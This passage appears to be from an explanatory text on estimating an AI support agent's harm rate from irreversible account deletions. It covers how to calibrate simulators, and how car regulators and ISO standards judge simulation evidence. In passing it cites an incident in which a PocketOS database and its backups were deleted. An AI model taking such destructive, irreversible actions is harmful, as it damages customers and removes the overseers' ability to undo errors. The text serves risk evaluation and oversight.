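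The support company could use 200 deletions as its pairs instead, but that would harm about 100 customers. At best, simulation somewhat reduces the amount of live exploration needed. If the company achieved the same reduction as the robot researchers, it could get the precision of 100 real deletions with 75 to 80, and would harm about 38 to 40 customers instead of 50.

The company could try to avoid the problem by measuring the simulator's error on something less dangerous, such as a milder or reversible version of the action. For example, it could hide disputed accounts for 60 days instead of deleting them and check how many rightful owners are harmed. Suppose the simulator predicts harm in 30% of these cases and the real figure is 40%. If the simulator predicts harm in 40% of permanent deletions, the company can add the same 10 points and estimate the true rate at 50%.

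This assumes that the simulator makes the same error about both actions. The data don't show whether the company should add 10 points or multiply by 40/30. Adding puts the agent's harm rate exactly at the limit, while multiplying gives 53% and a harm rate of 0.00107, just above it. The assumption fails if deletion does damage that hiding does not. For example, files shared with other customers may stay available when an account is hidden but disappear when it is deleted. The company should therefore choose a milder action that has as many of the same effects as possible.

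Past incidents provide evidence of real consequences without causing new harm. After the deletion of PocketOS's database, a tester could recreate the situation just before the command and check whether the simulator also destroys the backups. If it doesn't, the simulator is missing an important effect. But people report incidents because they ended badly, so they don't show how often the action does harm. If the company knew of 20 disputed deletions at other firms, all harmful, and used them as its pairs, it would conclude that every deletion does harm. To correct a rate, the company needs all deletions of a certain kind, including those nobody complained about. It also has to assume that the other firms' systems work like its own and that nobody has since repaired the fault.

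The company can also test the steps between an action and harm. Suppose it keeps backups, so that a deletion does lasting harm only if the person asking is not the owner and the backup fails. Staff decisions show that the person is not the owner in half of the disputes, and safe trials on test accounts show that 10% of backups fail. Multiplying the two gives harm in 5% of deletions, so a deletion rate of 0.002 gives a harm rate of 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001.

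This calculation assumes that the chain is complete and that backups fail equally often in every kind of case. Thieves may delete the backups of accounts they have hijacked. If that raises the failure rate to 80% when the person asking is not the owner, deletions do harm 40% of the time and the real harm rate is 0.0008, eight times the estimate. The company would have to measure backup failures in hijacked accounts specifically, which it can do without deleting any of them. Testing the parts is therefore the most useful of the three options when the company understands how the harm comes about, but it can't reveal a link that nobody has thought of.

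### When regulators accept simulation

Car regulators face the same problem, because they can't ask a manufacturer to endanger pedestrians on a public road. Their rules accept evidence from simulation if the manufacturer can show why the simulator can be trusted.

The most detailed rules in force are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards. They cover systems that help with steering and speed while a human driver stays responsible. Tests on public roads leave out safety-critical situations and failures. On a test track, the car has to respond to dummies, such as a pedestrian crossing its path at 5 km/h or a bicycle at 15 km/h. For other relevant scenarios, the manufacturer must provide further evidence, which may come from simulation.

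The test uses a dummy so that a collision hurts no one, but the car, its brakes and its sensors are real. The test therefore assumes that the car detects a dummy as well as it would a person. The regulation also requires tests at other speeds and angles and with other sizes of pedestrian, so that the result depends less on one set-up.

An annex describes how to judge a simulator by five properties:

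- capability: what it can simulate, and with what risks
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training its users need, and how well the manufacturer manages its use
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the system under test.

The manufacturer should compare simulated and real results on measurements such as positions, speeds and the moment of braking. It may validate the models of the car, its sensors and its surroundings separately or together. An assessor can run physical tests and ask the manufacturer to explain any differences. Most of the annex consists of recommendations, and it sets no numerical standard for accuracy. The manufacturer has to justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test.

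In June 2026 governments adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without human supervision. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the governments approved identical rules under two international agreements, one of which includes the United States, Canada and China. A UN official expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

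The draft relied on evidence from test tracks, real roads and simulation, together with audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It did not rely on explicit performance figures. The simulation company rFpro writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft required manufacturers to document their simulators' assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain differences from real results. Shortly before the vote, a proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have added a paragraph on documenting each simulator's scope and limitations.

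Since November 2026 there has also been an international standard, ISO/PAS 34506, for checking whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that the standard covers the simulator's performance, how it was developed and how it is used. The standard can support an application under the new UN rules but does not replace their requirements. Its principles are also meant to apply to ships and aircraft.

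The support company could likewise write down which consequences its simulator covers, check them against real cases where it can, and have someone outside the team repeat some of the checks. It is harder to justify relying on the simulator in cases that haven't been checked. UNECE asks for enough validation scenarios to give confidence that the simulator will perform the same way in others. For a car, part of that confidence comes from physics, because the same laws govern gentle and emergency braking, although tyres and brakes can behave differently at their limits. The support company has no comparable law for predicting what happens after a disputed deletion from what happens after a routine one.

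The regulation addresses remaining uncertainty with a safety margin. If the simulator predicts harm in 40% of deletions and the company's checks suggest that this prediction could be 15 points too low, the company should plan for 55%. The harm rate would then be 0.002 × 0.55 = 0.0011, and the agent would fail. But the 15 points came from checks on real cases. No such cases exist for a tool that nobody has used, so without a further assumption the company has to plan for harm every time the agent uses it.
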